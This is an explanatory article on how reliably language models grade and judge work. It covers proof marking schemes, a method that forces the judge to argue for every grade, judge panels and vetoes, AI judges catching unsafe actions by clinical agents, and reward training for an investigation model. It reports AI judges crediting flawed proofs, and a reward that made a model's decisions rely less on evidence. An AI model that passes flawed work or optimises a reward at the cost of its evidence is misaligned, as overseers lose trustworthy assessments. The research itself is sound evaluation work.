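The experts gave one proof 0 points because it began by defining the wrong graph. Without the marking scheme, Kimi-K2.5 gave it an average of 0.69 points and listed six major problems, including the graph. With the scheme, it gave the proof 7 points in all 16 attempts and called the same graph a viable reformulation. GPT-5 Mini flagged the definition as wrong even with the scheme, but gave credit for later steps that depended on it.

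The researchers attribute these cases, the most extreme they found, to the way a scheme divides a proof into separate items. A flawed proof that cites the right theorem at the right point seems to match each item, and a weak grader may not check whether an earlier mistake has undermined it.

Ospanov and colleagues' results don't clearly support their claim that larger models avoid this problem. Gemini 3 Pro penalised the same faulty definition and then gave full credit for the next two items, so its usual grade for that proof was 6. With the aids, GPT-5 went from marking about half a point too low to about one point too high, although its overall agreement with the experts improved. (One appendix reverses the direction of the change in GPT-5's marking, but the tables and worked examples support the direction given here.)

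This seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Ma and colleagues that a marking scheme removes most of the excess marks. The type of proof probably explains the difference. Ospanov and colleagues graded both types of proof with the same two models, and the table shows how far the average grade was above or below the experts' grade.

| Grader | Planted errors, without aids | Planted errors, with aids | AI-written proofs, without aids | AI-written proofs, with aids |
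|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.63 | +3.23 | +1.98 | +1.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −3.40 | +1.54 | +1.04 | +0.41 |

The aids raised the grades on proofs with planted errors and lowered them on the AI-written proofs from Ma and colleagues' collection. A proof with a planted error starts out as a correct solution, so it keeps the structure that the marking scheme describes, whereas an AI-written proof may go wrong in a way that looks nothing like the scheme. Tests that use only planted errors could therefore make marking schemes look worse than they are in practice.

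### Making the judge argue for every grade

Ospanov and colleagues also developed a grading method that forces the judge to consider alternatives:

1. The model makes the strongest case it can for each of the eight possible grades, from 0 to 7.
2. The same model, now acting as a judge, rates how well each case holds up against the proof, the reference solution and the marking scheme.
3. It goes on to rate some of the cases again, for a total of 16 ratings, and the method selects the grade whose case does best. Ties go to the lower grade.

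A formula decides which case to rate next:

priority = average rating + 0.25 × √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Ratings run from 0 to 1, t is the current round number, and n is how many times the model has rated that case. In round 16, a case that averages 0.8 over four ratings and a case with a single rating of 0.5 both have a priority of 1.09. The method therefore mostly examines promising grades but also returns to ones it has hardly examined.

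The researchers compared this with ordinary grading by Gemini 3 Pro:

| Method | Exactly the experts' grade | Average error | Average excess | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 36% | 1.66 points | +1.35 points | 0.45 |
| Most common grade in 16 attempts | 34% | 1.68 points | +1.38 points | 0.45 |
| Argue for every grade | 45% | 1.28 points | +0.34 points | 0.63 |

Repeating the judgment didn't help, because all 16 attempts gave the same grade for 38 of the 48 proofs. The benefit therefore came from making the model argue for grades it would not otherwise have considered. For the proof with the wrong graph, the model argued for 0 points because applying a valid theorem to the wrong graph proves nothing. To argue for 6, it had to claim that the student had corrected the mistake without saying so, which the text didn't support.

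Part of the improvement came from stricter grading. For one proof that the experts gave 5, the judge gave full ratings to both the case for 5 and the case for 7, and the tie-breaking rule happened to produce the right grade. But the correlation with the experts' grades was also higher, at 0.63 compared with 0.52 for the 16-attempt vote. Lowering every grade by the same amount wouldn't change that correlation, so the method also seems to have made Gemini better at telling good proofs from bad ones.

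The method doesn't help every model. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was already slightly too strict, and its agreement with the method was no better than with the best voting prompt. The method also needs a reference solution, so it can't grade a new theorem.

Simply telling a judge to be critical looks much less promising. In the study by Laddha and colleagues, this made one of the small judges reject many correct answers and barely affected the best two. With quick verdicts, Phi-4's accuracy went from 89.6% to 89.8%, and Qwen3-14B's from 89.5% to 89.4%. Both had little room to benefit because they only had to compare an answer with the correct one. Controlled tests of a plain "consider the opposite" prompt for judges seem to be rare.

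### Panels, vetoes and debates

Another way to get a second opinion is to use several judges. In the programming feedback study by Jain and colleagues, rejecting an item when at least four of the 14 judges objected caught more invalid feedback than a majority vote did. This minority veto worked because the judges were much more likely to miss a flaw than to invent one, so even a few objections were informative.

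At the rates in that study, if 75 of 1,000 items were invalid, the veto would catch 23 of them and the majority vote would catch 14. But the veto would also reject about 42 valid items, so nearly two thirds of its rejections would be mistakes.

A panel helps most when its members make different mistakes. The table compares the actual results with those expected if each of the 14 judges rejected 25% of the invalid feedback and 4% of the valid feedback, and their verdicts were independent.

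| Measure | If verdicts were independent | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid feedback caught by a majority | 1% | 19.2% |
| Invalid feedback caught by four vetoes | 48% | 30.9% |
| Valid feedback rejected by four vetoes | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The judges evidently tended to notice the same flaws, miss the same flaws and raise the same false alarms. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a similar pattern. Three language models judged 84 items that a cheaper kind of judge had confidently got wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121. One suggested reason is that the wording of a criterion can lead every judge to the same wrong answer.

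Adding a different kind of check seems to work better. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of AI agents doing clinical tasks. A rule-based program caught 71% of the faults, a majority vote of AI judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. If their misses were independent, we would expect about 96%. These rates don't show how many safe runs the combination would reject.

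The task's original grader caught 91% of the planted faults but accepted all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check. The rule-based program also flagged 9 of 587 unaltered runs that the original grader had accepted. In those 9 runs, the agent correctly placed no order but never looked up the laboratory result that would justify that decision.

Debate has done worse than simple voting. Laddha and colleagues had three judges give independent verdicts, then criticise one another's reasoning and revise their verdicts for up to five rounds. Three copies of Qwen3-4B reached 87.0% accuracy by debating, while one copy alone reached 87.8%. The best debate between different models was 3.3 points less accurate than its strongest member. Without debate, the best three-judge panel beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points.

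Laddha and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no verdict gives judges little to discuss, and that a confident judge can persuade another to abandon the right answer. They tested only one debate format, and only on answers with a known correct result.

### Training a model when to stop

In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) trained models to decide when an investigation has enough evidence to close. The cases came mainly from reports on transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects. The model sees a few pieces of evidence and a list of titles, and can request more items over up to 15 turns. It then either closes the case with a conclusion or leaves it open and states what is missing. The correct decision depends on whether the official investigation established the cause.

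In one case, a small plane failed to climb and hit trees. A later test found a weak cylinder in the engine, but the test was unsupervised and the maintenance records were missing. The official report left the cause of the power loss undetermined. An untrained model with 9 billion parameters blamed an engine defect and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash also closed the case, even though it wrote that the precise mechanical reason could not be determined.

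Bi and colleagues also tested whether the model closed the case less often when they removed the evidence behind a conclusion than when they removed the same number of other items. The last column shows the reduction in percentage points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two columns before it, so a model that never closes a case scores 50%.

| Model | Closed when it should | Left open when it should | Balanced accuracy | Drop without key evidence |
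|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 9B model | 81.2% | 18.7% | 49.9% | 5.8 |
| With a prompt to alternate reasoning and action | 63.8% | 31.7% | 47.7% | – |
| With a prompt to keep a list of hypotheses | 92.8% | 17.9% | 55.3% | – |
| Trained on example investigations | 44.9% | 93.5% | 69.2% | 26.1 |
| Then rewarded for the right decision | 81.2% | 85.4% | 83.3% | 15.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 58.5% | 79.3% | 7.2 |

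Training improved the decision far more than either prompt did. But prompts can have a larger effect on other models, as when Handler and colleagues added a safety rule to medical questions.

A rule that ignored the evidence and used only the kind of agency that had investigated would score 83.0%, so the 83.3% is less impressive than it looks. When Bi and colleagues compared cases from the same source, where that rule scores 50%, the rewarded model scored 74.1%. The test had only 64 cases, and the researchers had used 22 of them when choosing which version of the model to keep.

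#### What the reward cost

The last stage of training used a reward similar to the one in the hypothesis about AI judges. The reward was +1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, with deductions for formatting errors and for going beyond six turns. Investigations shortened from 5.5 turns to 4.6, and decisions became more accurate.

But those decisions also depended less on the evidence. Removing the key evidence reduced closures by 15.9 points, compared with 26.1 before this stage. In the 20 cases where the missing evidence didn't seem to appear elsewhere in the file, the effect fell from 23.3 points to 5.0. The share of answers that discussed alternative explanations fell from 38% to 17%.

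This is some of the closest evidence for the hypothesis, but it doesn't separate the effect of rewarding the decision from the effect of pressure to be brief. An investigator also differs from most judges in choosing what evidence to collect.

When Bi and colleagues added an AI judge's checklist score for answer quality to every reward, the model closed only 17.4% of the cases it should have closed. Counting the score only when the decision was right avoided this, but balanced accuracy reached only 73.0%.

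The list of hypotheses shows more clearly what forced alternatives can do. In the example investigations, the model had to mark each hypothesis as open, favoured or weakened as new evidence arrived. When the researchers removed these lists from the training examples, accuracy didn't clearly change, but the effect of removing key evidence shrank from 26.1 points to 8.7. This difference is uncertain in this small group but clear across a larger set of 62 cases. Asking the untrained model to keep the same kind of list barely changed its accuracy, so the model may have needed to learn how to use it.

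### Knowledge, a closer look or a stricter standard?

In medicine, the most convincing improvement came from lists that contained the right diagnosis, which students could recognise even if they hadn't thought of it. The hand-written checks for reports seem to work differently. Opus passed three quarters of the reports with a missing finding when it had no criteria, but every judge tested caught every flaw when using the checks. Six short questions can't have taught these models much, so they probably made the models look for flaws, or made it clear that completeness counted.

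Marking schemes add more knowledge by listing the steps a proof needs, but they can still fail when the grader doesn't check whether the proof takes those steps. Thinking of the right answer wasn't enough for the medical students who wrote down the correct diagnosis and then chose another. GPT-5 Mini likewise identified the broken definition but gave credit for the steps that relied on it. Asking that grader for more possible flaws wouldn't help unless doing so also changed how it weighed them.

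Higher pass marks, vetoes and longer checklists can all catch more flaws simply by making a judge stricter, but this can also cause more false alarms, as it can when doctors order more tests. Researchers often can't tell whether a judge is stricter or is looking more closely, because they report only how well it agrees with people. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and focused on agreement rates, kappa and correlations because the studies commonly reported them. Making an overly lenient judge stricter can raise its agreement with experts even when it hasn't become any better at finding flaws.
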